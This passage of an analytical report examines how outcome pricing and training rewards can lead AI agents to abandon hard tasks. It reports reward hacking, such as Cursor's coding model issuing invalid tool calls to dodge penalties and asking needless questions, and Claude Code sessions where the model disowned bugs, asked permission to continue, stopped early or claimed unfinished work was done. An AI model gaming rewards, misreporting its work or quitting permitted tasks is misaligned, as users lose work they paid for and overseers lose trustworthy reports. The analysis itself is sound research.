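This kind of pricing is most developed in customer service. Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for Fin, its customer-service agent. A resolution counts as an outcome if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Fin treats 24 hours of silence after its last answer as a resolution, so the client pays $0.99 even if a customer leaves out of frustration. Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

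Intercom charges nothing when Fin passes a customer to a person, whether because Fin can't resolve the question, the customer asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration. It also charges nothing when Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't answer. As in the example, Intercom therefore earns nothing when Fin hands over a hard case.

Intercom makes an exception for planned handovers. According to its *Understanding Fin outcomes*, since 12 March 2026 it has charged the same $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end with a person taking over. Before then, its basic billing unit was the resolution. The change makes sense where Fin has collected the facts and a person must make the decision. But some handovers now earn Intercom as much as a resolution, possibly for less computing. The client decides where to place these handovers, which limits how far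 Intercom could exploit this.

A customer's silence is weak evidence of success, and paying for it can reward false completion by making a poor answer more profitable than an honest handover. Suppose the agent gives a stock answer to a hard case at a cost of $0.05, and one customer in five leaves and never returns, which counts as a resolution. At $1 per resolution, the operator makes $0.15 on average, compared with nothing for handing the case over and a loss of $0.50 for a real attempt.

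Clients have disputed whether a customer's silence should count as a resolution. In a forum thread by the client bosbeest (2025), *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, Intercom admitted that it had wrongly told clients they would not pay for a conversation if one of their staff replied after Fin. They do pay, unless the customer has asked for more help. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, describes a setting that makes Fin collect information before a handover. If a customer asks for a person but then goes silent without supplying the information, the client still pays.

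Zendesk, a competitor, applies a stricter test. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfied the request. A conversation that passes is a "verified resolution" and counts against the client's paid allowance, while one that fails is a "contained resolution" and does not. Handovers to a person don't count either. If the judging model is accurate, a stock answer is therefore less likely to earn money than under Fin's terms. But handing over a hard case still costs Zendesk nothing.

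Zendesk counts resolutions less strictly in its reports than in its billing. Since 18 May 2026, the automation rate it shows clients has included contained resolutions, according to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*. If 50 of 100 conversations were verified and another 15 were contained, the rate would have risen from 50% to 65% with no change in the agent. A manager judged on that rate would have little reason to object when customers give up.

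On 14 April 2026, HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, switched from charging $1.00 per conversation handled by its AI agent to $0.50 per resolved conversation, according to CMSWire's *HubSpot shifts Breeze AI agents to pay per result pricing*. The agent resolves 65% of conversations, so at that rate HubSpot's average income per conversation fell from $1.00 to about 33 cents. Resolving one more conversation now earns HubSpot 50 cents, whereas before it earned nothing extra. This gives HubSpot a new reason to finish cases that cost less than 50 cents to resolve, but still no immediate reason to attempt more expensive ones.

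Sierra, which also sells customer-service agents, agrees with each client on what counts as an outcome and usually doesn't charge for escalations. It distinguishes simple questions from problems that would normally take a 20-minute call with technical support. If it charges more for the harder problems, they could be worth attempting.

How often a real case isn't worth attempting depends on computing costs, which these sellers don't list alongside their prices. At $0.99 per resolution, an attempt that costs 20 cents is worth making if it has at least a 20% chance of success. A BABA-Bench run cost an average of 20 cents with the cheapest model and $5.46 with the most expensive, which would lose money even if success were certain. The benchmark's simulated patient cases are probably longer than most customer questions, so the problem should be smaller for a question about refunds than for a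 dispute that takes dozens of steps.

The terms show what the sellers charge for, but not whether any seller has set its agent to avoid expensive cases. Fin passes frustrated customers to a person by default, but a seller that cared only about good service might choose the same default. The claim that operators drop hard cases under these schemes is therefore a prediction from the incentives. Testing it would require records of how much computing an agent used on each case before handing it over, ideally from before and after a change like HubSpot's.

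### Bounties for agents that pay their own way

A bounty pays whoever completes a particular task. The scheme becomes harsher when the agent has to cover its own running costs from what it earns. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse agents that hold funds, for instance in a cryptocurrency wallet, and buy their own computing. Such an agent can keep going only if its expected revenue over a period covers its costs:

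E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The terms are, in order, the costs of running the model, outside tools, servers, payment fees, and failures and retries. The last term means that an agent that keeps trying after a failure spends money it needs to survive.

A bounty can at least reflect the difficulty of the task. The hard case above loses 50 cents at a bounty of $1 but gains 40 cents at $4. Even with a large enough bounty, a hard task can be a bad choice for an agent with little money. Suppose an agent has $5, and each attempt at a $40 bounty costs $1 and has a 10% chance of success. Each attempt earns $3 on average after costs, but there is a 59% chance that the agent will fail five times and run out of money. An agent that has to stay solvent would do better to take small, reliable jobs first. A human operator with many such agents could absorb the losses and would want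 them all to try the hard task.

Payment schemes that reward dropping hard work remain mostly thought experiments, although simulated versions exist. In the OPPO AI Agent Team's *EcoGym* (2026), a model plays a freelancer who chooses from a job board that lists the difficulty and pay of each job. A second model checks the work before payment, and the simulation deducts living costs. Average income over a simulated year ranged from about $242 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to $2,697 for Gemini 3 Pro. Income alone can't show whether a low-earning model avoided hard jobs or attempted them and failed.

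### Contracts that pay for performance

Saig and several co-authors have worked out how much a client should pay for results when it can't see what the provider does. In the 2024 proposal, the client commits in advance to a payment for each level of quality, an automatic evaluator scores the output, and the provider chooses the model that maximises its profit. For code that either passes its tests or fails, the best contract pays only for a pass. If the better model has pass rate p₁ and cost c₁, and the cheaper one has p₂ and c₂, the provider will choose the better model when the payment t satisfies

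t ≥ (c₁ − c₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

The required payment rises as the gap between the models' pass rates narrows. If the better model costs 10 cents more, pass rates of 90% and 80% require a payment of $1.00, while pass rates of 50% and 25% require 40 cents. When Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of CodeLlama on two sets of programming problems, the easier set needed the higher payment because the models' results on it were closer together.

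The same formula covers quitting if we treat it as a model that costs nothing and never succeeds. The condition then becomes t ≥ c₁/p₁, so the minimum payment depends heavily on difficulty. For the hard case above, the payment must be at least 0.80/0.30, or $2.67. A payment high enough to stop a provider from switching to a cheaper model may therefore be too low to stop it from giving up.

To test contracts for open-ended conversation, Saig and colleagues used scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 had given to answers from three Llama 2 models. Among contracts that never paid less for a higher score, the one that minimised the client's largest possible payment paid nothing for the lowest score, a base rate for scores in between and a bonus for the highest. Clients seldom know a provider's costs, so the proposal also covers contracts that work for any costs up to a known limit. In this test, using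 such a contract raised the lowest expected payment by 15%.

Checking quality also costs money, and the 2026 proposal addresses that cost. An adaptive contract starts with a cheap check and adds an expensive one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. In one case, Saig and colleagues used 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, and assumed that an answer better than a reference answer was worth $2 to the client. The cheap check tested whether the answer was longer than 250 characters. The best contract paid $0.03 for each long answer without further checks. It required short answers to be compared with the reference and paid $0.47 for each one that was better. Under this contract, the provider profited most by using the best of the three models, and the client kept an average of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the closest contract without a second stage.

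A second case used 500 real software problems from SWE-Bench, with two tests as the cheaper check and eight more as the more expensive one. When tests cost little, it was best to run the extra eight on work that had passed both of the first two. As the cost rose, it was better to run them only on work that had failed both, and eventually not at all. The first of these policies would best expose agents that satisfy a few obvious tests and stop.

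For both proposals, Saig and colleagues used benchmark scores and estimated costs to calculate how a profit-maximising provider would respond. No provider worked under the contracts. Whether such contracts will spread is also uncertain. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) suggests that payment for computing may remain the norm if AI providers compete mainly on performance.

### Agents that share a chore

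Outcome pay has a further weakness when several agents work on one task, because each benefits from the others' effort. *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, 2025) studies this in "labour games", where a group must complete U units of work within T time steps. An agent incurs a small penalty r for each step it works, and if the work is unfinished at the end, every agent incurs its own larger penalty f. The ratio f/r is the agent's labour capacity, the number of units it could do before its total penalty for working exceeded its penalty for failure.

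Suppose a task needs four units of work within ten steps, and each unit lowers an agent's payoff by 1. If failure lowers its payoff by 6, the agent would do up to six units of work to avoid failing, so its capacity is 6 and it would rather do the whole task than fail. But it gains nothing by starting early, and if it waits, another agent may do some of the work. It therefore does best to wait six steps and work through the last four. If another agent does one unit in the meantime, it waits one step longer. Schiavone and colleagues prove that an agent that knows nothing about the others' incentives will always finish at the last possible step if its capacity is large enough to cover the whole task.

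If failure costs the agent only 3, its capacity is 3. Doing all four units would cost more than failing, so an agent acting alone does nothing. Schiavone and colleagues find that even in a group, agents with less capacity tend not to contribute, and tasks that need several agents' labour often go unfinished.

A delayed task may still get done, so delay is different from abandonment. But real agents often need to retry failed work, which never happens in the game, and an agent that has waited until the last possible step has no time for a second attempt. The result also depends on a fixed deadline with no reward for finishing early. Schiavone and colleagues illustrated the result with agents trained by reinforcement learning inside the game, not with language models, so it is a prediction about which behavior shared pay rewards, not an observation of commercial agents.

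### Evidence from people paid by results

Governments have paid human providers by outcome on a large scale. The UK's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid contractors mainly for getting long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. Critics warn that such schemes lead providers to concentrate on the clients who are easiest to place ("creaming") and neglect the hardest ("parking"). The government tried to prevent both by paying more for harder groups. It offered up to about £3,800 for a young jobseeker and up to about £13,700 for some people who had long received sickness benefits.

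The higher payments were not enough. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in 2014 that the main contractors planned to spend about £630 on each participant in the harder-to-help groups, 54% less than the £1,360 they had planned when the programme began. Part of the cut may reflect lower income, because fewer people in these groups found work than the government had expected. But the stopping condition also predicts such a cut when the chance of success falls. Benefit categories are also a crude measure of difficulty, so contractors could still favour the easier clients within each group.

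Crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments, usually earn nothing for a task they leave unfinished. Han and colleagues, in *All Those Wasted Hours* (2019), surveyed these workers, studied logs from a large job judging search results, and ran controlled experiments. They found that workers often abandoned tasks without submitting them, and that the firms offering the work could not see this unpaid effort. All-or-nothing pay did not keep these workers from quitting, perhaps because some discovered only after starting that a task would take longer than the pay justified.

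Both precedents differ from the case of AI agents. An employment adviser has limited hours, so helping a hard-to-place jobseeker leaves less time for easier ones. An operator can often run more copies of an agent, which removes that reason for creaming, though each attempt still costs money. A neglected jobseeker may also have had nowhere else to go, whereas when a customer-service agent hands over a hard case, the customer reaches a member of staff. The main loss is then the client's money, unless the agent ends the conversation with a poor answer instead of handing over the case.

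People respond to pay directly, but a payment scheme affects a language model only through its operator or its training. Pay is therefore less certain to change a model's behavior than a person's, but an operator that did act on the incentive could apply one setting to every case at once.

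## Training rewards that teach models to stop early

A training reward shapes the model itself, so it can teach the model to quit even if nobody pays for computing once the model is in use. Usually, a run receives a single score only when it ends, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model largely controls when a run ends, because the marker that ends an answer is one of the tokens it can write. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that developers commonly give late rewards the same weight as early ones.

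This basic reward gives a model no reason to quit. Stopping at once and failing after a long attempt both score 0, so any chance of success makes trying better on average. The incentive to quit comes from what developers add to the reward and from what the grader misses.

### A charge for every step

Suppose that a finished task scores 1 and training deducts 0.01 for each step. A 30-step task then costs 0.30 whether or not the agent succeeds, while an agent that calls "finish" at once pays for one step. If p is the chance of success, trying scores higher on average only if

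p − 0.30 > −0.01

so p must be more than 29%. The threshold is 4% for a 5-step task and 79% for an 80-step task. From 101 steps upwards, trying can't beat quitting even if success is certain.

Failed attempts often run longer than successful ones, which raises the threshold. If success takes 30 steps but a failing agent continues to a limit of 150, trying scores better than quitting immediately only when the chance of success is above 68%. If the agent can recognise failure after 10 steps and stop, the threshold falls to about 11%. So the same charge that rewards giving up at the start also rewards the useful skill of recognising failure early.

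Training can favour quitting even if the model never does these sums. Many current methods, including the widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), sample several attempts at the same task and compare each score with the group's average. Training then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose the model quits at once in four of eight attempts and tries in the other four, succeeding once. Each attempt that quits scores −0.01, the success scores 0.70, and the three failures score −0.30 each, for an average of −0.03. The four attempts that quit are each 0.02 above the average, or 0.08 in total, while the other four are 0.08 below it in total. The update therefore favours quitting overall. It also makes the successful approach more likely, so a model that learns this approach quickly may raise its success rate past the 29% threshold before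 quitting becomes dominant.

*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes an agent that searches for proofs about security protocols and loses one point per step, an approach borrowed from the mathematics system AlphaProof. A step charge can also help an agent learn. In MountainCar, a standard exercise, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) found that charging one point per step gave the agent something to learn from on every move, so that finding the goal was no longer the main obstacle. But the car can end the charges only by reaching the top, while a language-model agent can nearly always end them by stopping.

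### Earlier cases from games and imitation

Researchers ran into this problem before they trained language models this way. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second program, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's, and the agent scores well when the discriminator can't. Early in training the difference is obvious, so under one common scoring formula most steps receive a negative score. Ending the episode implicitly scores zero, so agents commonly learned to end episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

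Another common formula had the opposite fault. It gave only positive scores, so an agent could collect more points by looping near the expert's path than by finishing the task. Kostrikov and colleagues corrected both faults by having the agent learn a score for the state after an episode ends, which had been zero by default. Their result suggests that a penalty's size matters less than how it compares with the value of stopping.

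A better-known case comes from the video game Road Runner, in which the player flees a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that died on purpose at a precise moment in Level 1. Dying there made the agent repeat part of the level, where it earned more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Earlier researchers had found the same exploit. The agent died to keep scoring points, not to escape a penalty. It resembles the operator that drops a hard task because an easier one is available.

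Saunders and colleagues trained a program to block fatal moves on Level 1. An early version stopped the agent's usual way of quitting but left its reason for quitting in place, and after 16 million frames of play the agent had found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote.

### Length penalties and failing briefly

When training penalizes a language model's effort, it usually penalizes the length of its answers. Developers have a good reason to do this, because training without a length penalty tends to make answers longer. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked simple questions that a model already answered correctly at the first attempt and found that its answers to them kept getting longer as training went on. So training tends to produce too much effort by default, at least in written reasoning, and a length penalty starts out as a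 correction.

Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, gives an exact formula for such a penalty. Training samples several answers to each problem and calculates for each one

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest answers in the group. A correct answer receives λ as a bonus or penalty. A wrong answer receives λ only if it is negative, and otherwise 0. Training multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the ordinary score.

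Suppose one wrong answer to a problem is 1,000 tokens long and another is 9,000. λ is 0.5 for the short answer and −0.5 for the long one. The rule for wrong answers changes the 0.5 to 0 and leaves the −0.5 as it is, so the long answer scores lower. A model that is going to fail therefore scores better by stopping early, but it gains nothing by stopping before 5,000 tokens, because any wrong answer up to that length would also have scored 0.

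The weight, w, determines how strongly this discourages effort. If the shortest attempt in a group is sure to fail and the longest succeeds with probability p, the shortest scores 0 and the longest scores p − w/2 on average. At a weight of 1, the long attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than half the time, while at a weight of 0.2 it needs to succeed only more than 10% of the time. Kimi Team also left the penalty out of the first phase of training, where it could slow learning.

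When every attempt at a problem fails, even a length penalty with a small weight can influence training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong answers does on other problems. This happens because GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's scores are. With a weight of 0.01, the two wrong answers score 0 and −0.005. After the division, they become +1 and −1, almost exactly as they would with a weight of 1.

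Kimi Team's method omits this division. The company Cursor dropped it when training its coding agent because, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the division greatly magnified small differences in behaviour among equally correct attempts. Cursor does penalise length, counting tool calls and turns as well as tokens across an agent's whole run. Each extra bit of effort adds less to the penalty as the run gets longer, which is meant to spare hard tasks. A separate penalty applies when the agent writes a to-do list and leaves items unfinished.

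Many length penalties apply only to correct answers. In a common version described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer scores 1 minus a small penalty per token, and a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. *Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) moves Kimi Team's formula toward this approach to avoid discouraging a model from trying harder on difficult problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) eases the penalty on hard problems only for correct answers, so long wrong answers to those problems can still be penalized.

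Applying a length penalty only to correct answers removes the reward for failing briefly, but it can still reward a quick guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point. If a guess is right 30% of the time, and careful work is right 35% of the time but loses 0.2 points for length when correct, the guess scores 0.30 on average and the careful work 0.28. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that predicts search queries, similarly objects that a length penalty can't distinguish an answer that is short because the case is obvious from one that is short because the model guessed a popular query. When the developers kept penalizing length, the model eventually stopped writing out its reasoning before it had learned to do without it.

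### Hard problems that teach nothing

Comparing attempts within a group can also prevent a model from learning from hard problems. If every attempt fails and there is no length penalty, every score is zero and equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the model. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, gives the example of four failed runs that all score 0. This can happen even when the model is capable of solving the problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all attempts in a group of 16 will fail 72% of the time.

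Such problems can make up much of a training set. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls them the "dead zone" and reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems within 16 attempts. Near misses also get the same score as hopeless attempts. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off two others. One agent reads the list of alarms and says the job is done, while another moves the wake-up alarm and turns off one of the other two. Both score zero, so training treats the agent that quit the same as the one that did most of the work.

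A missing signal doesn't itself reward quitting, but it leaves the model's behaviour on hard problems to be shaped by whatever else the training rewards or penalises. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) studied penalties for specific bad actions, such as running a destructive command. When every attempt fails, they point out, the penalty is often the only signal left to learn from, and the easiest way to avoid it is to do nothing, which they call the "inaction trap". When they trained agents on the penalty alone, success fell to zero in every repetition of the experiment.

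That experiment removed the reward for success, which a developer is unlikely to do on purpose. When the reward was kept, the penalty did not make agents passive. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, a small model trained with both took about 13 productive actions per run, compared with about 4 for one trained on success alone. Its harmful actions fell from 3.7 per run to 0.7, and the success rates, 10% and 12%, were too close to tell apart. Penalties for specific bad actions therefore look much safer than a penalty on every step. Penalizing every step would also go against Li and Shi's design rules, since an agent can always avoid unproductive steps by taking none.

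Easier training problems also affect how a model handles hard ones, because the model learns mostly from them. *POPE* (2026) reports that as a model begins to solve some easy problems, it gets worse at solving other, harder ones. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training and found that the model's relative performance was worse when a larger share of problems had no correct attempt (a correlation of −0.86). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will also fail more problems completely.

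A length limit can add to this. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used the simplest length penalty, truncation, which cuts off any answer that exceeds a fixed length and scores it zero. They sampled 16 answers to each problem. Early in training, all 16 scored zero on nearly half the problems, mostly because every answer ran over the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that this biases the model towards short, easy problems that it can already solve.

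Later in training, easy problems also became an obstacle. The model solved close to 40% of problems on every attempt, and these answers were short. In one run with a limit of 4,000 tokens, answers settled at about 2,000, even though longer ones weren't penalized. Liu and colleagues then replaced every problem on which all the answers scored the same. Answers first became shorter, then grew until they used the full limit. Because the change removed both the problems the model always failed and those it always solved, it doesn't show which had kept the answers short.

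*The Halt Vector* (2026) analyzed eight stored attempts at each of 3,000 problems. Correct answers took about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones, so a limit that is generous for an easy problem can make a hard one impossible. The paper calculated that a reward based on a single token limit would have left about 52% of the problems with no useful signal, which is similar to the earlier figure.

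A common fix now is to discard problems on which every attempt fails, but a model then trains on a hard problem only once it can sometimes solve it. Habits formed on easier problems must therefore determine whether it keeps trying, says it is stopping or claims success on tasks it still can't solve. This fits Smyth and colleagues' suggestion that false reports may result from training tasks that were too easy.

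### Graders that see only part of the work

A grader that checks only part of a task can reward stopping early as much as finishing, even without a penalty for each step. Suppose a task has ten parts of three steps each, and the grader tests only the first two parts. An agent that completes all ten scores 1, and so does one that stops after six steps, so training doesn't favor finishing the task. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the full task scores 0.70 and the partial one scores 0.94, because every step after the tested parts pass lowers the score.

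This depends on the tested parts being predictable. If the grader picked two of the ten parts at random, an agent that did eight would pass 62% of the time and score 0.38 on average, well below the 0.70 for doing all ten. The coding agents that Fu described guessed what the grader would look at, as one would expect if its checks were easy to predict.

In mathematics, training rewards usually don't check the reasoning. Kimi Team found that some hard problems have answers that are easy to guess, so a model could get full marks without solving them. The team removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions from the training set. It also had a model guess the answers to the remaining questions without any reasoning, and removed those it got right within eight guesses.

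The clearest case in a commercial product comes from Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, partly on real users' sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, meaning a garbled request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could never receive a negative score. If success had scored +1 and failure −1, for instance, an invalid call would have been the better choice whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

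Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward would eventually have favoured editing over asking, and Jackson and colleagues say the share of edits would have fallen steeply if they had not changed the reward. This is the needless handing back described earlier, and here the cause is known. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but reinforcement alone would produce the same pattern, because runs with broken calls escaped the penalty and training therefore discouraged them less than honest failures.

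Cursor's report is the strongest evidence here that a reward taught an agent in real use to avoid hard tasks, because the company could see the reward, the behaviour and the gap between them. But it is still one company's account of its own model, without a controlled comparison.

### What accuracy figures can hide

However, a good deal of evidence suggests that length penalties do little harm. Liu and colleagues' full method used simple truncation to cut the length of a model's answers by more than 70% with no loss of accuracy. They attribute the losses in earlier studies almost entirely to poor training methods rather than to the penalty itself. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time comparing training methods. They concluded that length penalties mainly change how quickly a model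 reaches its best performance and have little effect on how good that performance is.

Results from smaller studies are more mixed. Ning and colleagues cut reasoning tokens by 53% in one version of a small model with no loss of accuracy on school-level mathematics, but a second version lost 3 percentage points of accuracy. In *The Halt Vector*, a simple length penalty shortened answers to competition problems by 6% and lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 80.3%, a difference that could well be due to chance.

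These figures are good evidence that models write a lot of unnecessary text, but much weaker evidence about quitting, because nearly all of them are averages over easy and hard problems. In the *Halt Vector* set, the model solved 57% of problems on all eight attempts, 17% on none, and the remaining 26% on some. If a penalty cut the success rate on that 26% from 50% to 40%, average accuracy would fall by only 2.6 points. On the 17% it never solved, the model could give up after one line every time without changing average accuracy.

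Work from 2026 has started to separate results by difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length matters mainly on questions a model answers correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. On these questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or much longer. A length penalty could do the most harm here, and an average over a whole test would largely hide that harm.

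Ma and colleagues ran the closest test with agents. They trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on AppWorld, the set of personal-app tasks mentioned earlier, with and without a discount that lowers a reward's value for each turn it takes to arrive. At 5% per turn, the final reward counts for 81% of its full value at the start of a 5-turn run and 23% at the start of a 30-turn run. The discount shortened the runs, but the agents completed fewer of the hard tasks. Agents trained without it did better at all three sizes.

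Ma and colleagues also tested GiGPO, an existing method that applies the 5% discount by default. With the largest model, GiGPO completed 57% of the standard test tasks, compared with 75% for plain GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the discount, but the gap was only about 2 points with the smallest model, and the two methods differ in other ways.

A discount is a milder incentive to stop than a penalty per step, because it reduces the reward for slow success but doesn't make a long failure worse than a short one. The discount still lowered the completion rate on hard tasks, which suggests that stronger penalties could too. But an agent can finish sooner and fail more often because it gives up or because it rushes, and turn counts and completion rates can't distinguish the two. Vasudevan and colleagues counted the runs that already trained models chose to end with work unfinished.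 Making the same count for one model trained with and without a penalty would show whether the penalty makes it give up more often.

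## Abandonment by agents in real use

The most detailed public record of an agent stopping early in real work comes from one engineering team. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the issue's title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted the analysis behind the issue, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude wrote from his logs. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

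### What the stop script counted

Vanik had written a script that Claude Code ran whenever the model ended its turn. The script searched the model's last message for certain phrases, and if it found one, it blocked the stop and sent back an instruction to keep working. It did this 173 times between 8 and 25 March.

| What the phrase suggested | Flags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disowning a problem | 73 | "not caused by my changes" |
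| Asking permission to go on | 40 | "should I continue?" |
| Stopping early | 18 | "good stopping point" |
| Calling a fault a known limitation | 14 | "future work" |
| Blaming the length of the session | 4 | "getting long" |

The categories add up to 149 and the daily log to 176, so the total of 173 is approximate. Only 62 of the 149 flags were for announcing a stop or asking permission to continue. The 73 flags for disowning a problem are harder to interpret, because an agent that says it did not cause a test failure may be right. The script replied to the model that every test had passed before it started. The team's rule required this, but the script could not check that it was true.

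Matching phrases also produces false positives and false negatives. "Existing bug" is on the list, so a report that the agent had fixed an existing bug would trigger the script. An agent that stops silently or falsely claims to have finished would usually not trigger it, and those two forms made up about 80% of the runs with unread files in the file-review experiment. The script checks for disowning first and stops at the first match, so a message that both disowns a problem and asks permission counts only as disowning. According to Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion*, a model that can't write "pre-existing" writes instead that the bug belongs in a separate refactor. That page gives no counts, but the claim is plausible.

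The script flagged roughly 4 in every 100 replies, based on the approximately 3,975 prompts the team sent between 8 March and 1 April. It could fire only once per turn, so no reply was counted twice. This rate comes from one team doing unusually demanding work, such as drivers for graphics processors, often with several agents running at once.

The behaviour seems to have become more common after 8 March, but it wasn't new. The analysis lists six times before that date when the user had to correct the model for disowning a problem, and 13 times afterwards. It also cites zero flags before 8 March as proof that the behaviour was new, but Vanik added each phrase after an incident, so the script was probably not running before the incidents began.

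The logs of tool calls are better evidence of reduced effort because they don't depend on wording. The model read 6.6 files for every edit from 30 January to 12 February, but only 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Some of the change could reflect different work, because the early figure comes from only about 1,160 edits, against nearly 15,000 in March, and the team had meanwhile gone from running one to three sessions at once to ten or more. Editing without reading saves effort in the same way as leaving 69 files unopened in the 80-file case, but it isn't abandonment either.

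### Which changes altered the price of effort

On 23 April Anthropic published its own investigation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It traced users' complaints to three product changes, only some of which discouraged effort.

The clearest case is the default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lowered it from high to medium on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. Lowering it has much the same effect as raising the cost of an attempt in the stopping condition, because it steers the model towards putting less effort into every step. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default.

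On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. It withdrew the instruction four days later. The instruction did not limit the model's work, such as how many files it could open, but one evaluation still showed a 3% drop for two models. A limit on the final reply could also leave less room to say that something is unfinished, although Anthropic does not report that this happened.

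The remaining change was a bug, and it did not alter the penalty for effort. From 26 March to 10 April, once a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. The model then continued without a record of why it had made its previous edits, which lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, but nothing in the account suggests that this affected the model's decisions.

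Only the effort setting can have contributed to Vanik's flags, because the last flag came on 25 March, the day before the bug appeared. Even that explanation fits poorly, because the number of files read per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before the setting changed. Vanik's analysis also estimates the length of the model's reasoning from a log field that closely tracks it. The median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after 12 March, with the lower default in force, so most of the decline came before Anthropic changed the setting.

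Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Code in February, so the early sessions may partly reflect the previous model. Another explanation in the analysis was a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, rejected this explanation, writing as bcherny that the change affected only the display.

In a separate exchange, bcherny examined five transcripts from another user whose sessions had all run at high effort. He pointed to "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. If that also happened in Vanik's sessions, the model was reducing its effort on some turns without any change in the setting. But five transcripts are too few to show how often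 this happens, and the errors in them were made-up facts rather than cases of stopping early.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, concluded from Anthropic's account that the harness was to blame rather than the models. That conclusion is fair for the three faults Anthropic found, but it doesn't settle what caused the February decline, which Anthropic's account does not address.

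### Who gained from less effort

Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced effort to save money. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), Anthropic denied that the change was related to a shortage of computing capacity. It said it reduced effort because long reasoning made the program appear frozen, and added that lower effort made customers' allowances last longer.

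Because of the flat-fee problem described earlier, Anthropic had a financial incentive for the model to write less. Vanik estimates that the team's use in March would have cost $42,121 at the per-token prices of Amazon's cloud service, while the subscriptions cost $400. Anthropic's own computing costs were presumably well below those prices, but a customer like this was very probably unprofitable, and shorter output would have reduced the loss. This doesn't show that Anthropic made the change to save money, because the same change would also have made sense for a company that cared only about waiting times.

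The analysis also argues the opposite, that shallow reasoning costs the seller more because the model makes mistakes and has to try again. It estimates that shallow reasoning uses 15 to 20 times as much computing per useful result. This estimate is unreliable because it relies on a February log of 1,498 requests to the model, while the team sent 5,608 prompts that month. Every prompt needs at least one request, so the log must be incomplete. The argument is still reasonable, since under a flat fee the seller also pays for the retries.

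Fortune (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had since switched its business customers to paying by consumption, which one analyst thought could triple the bill for heavy users. The switch would weaken the incentive, because a seller paid by the token loses revenue when its agent stops early. Comparing how often agents stop early under the two kinds of contract would be a good test of whether billing matters, but it would require Anthropic's own records.

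### Requests for permission and imaginary deadlines

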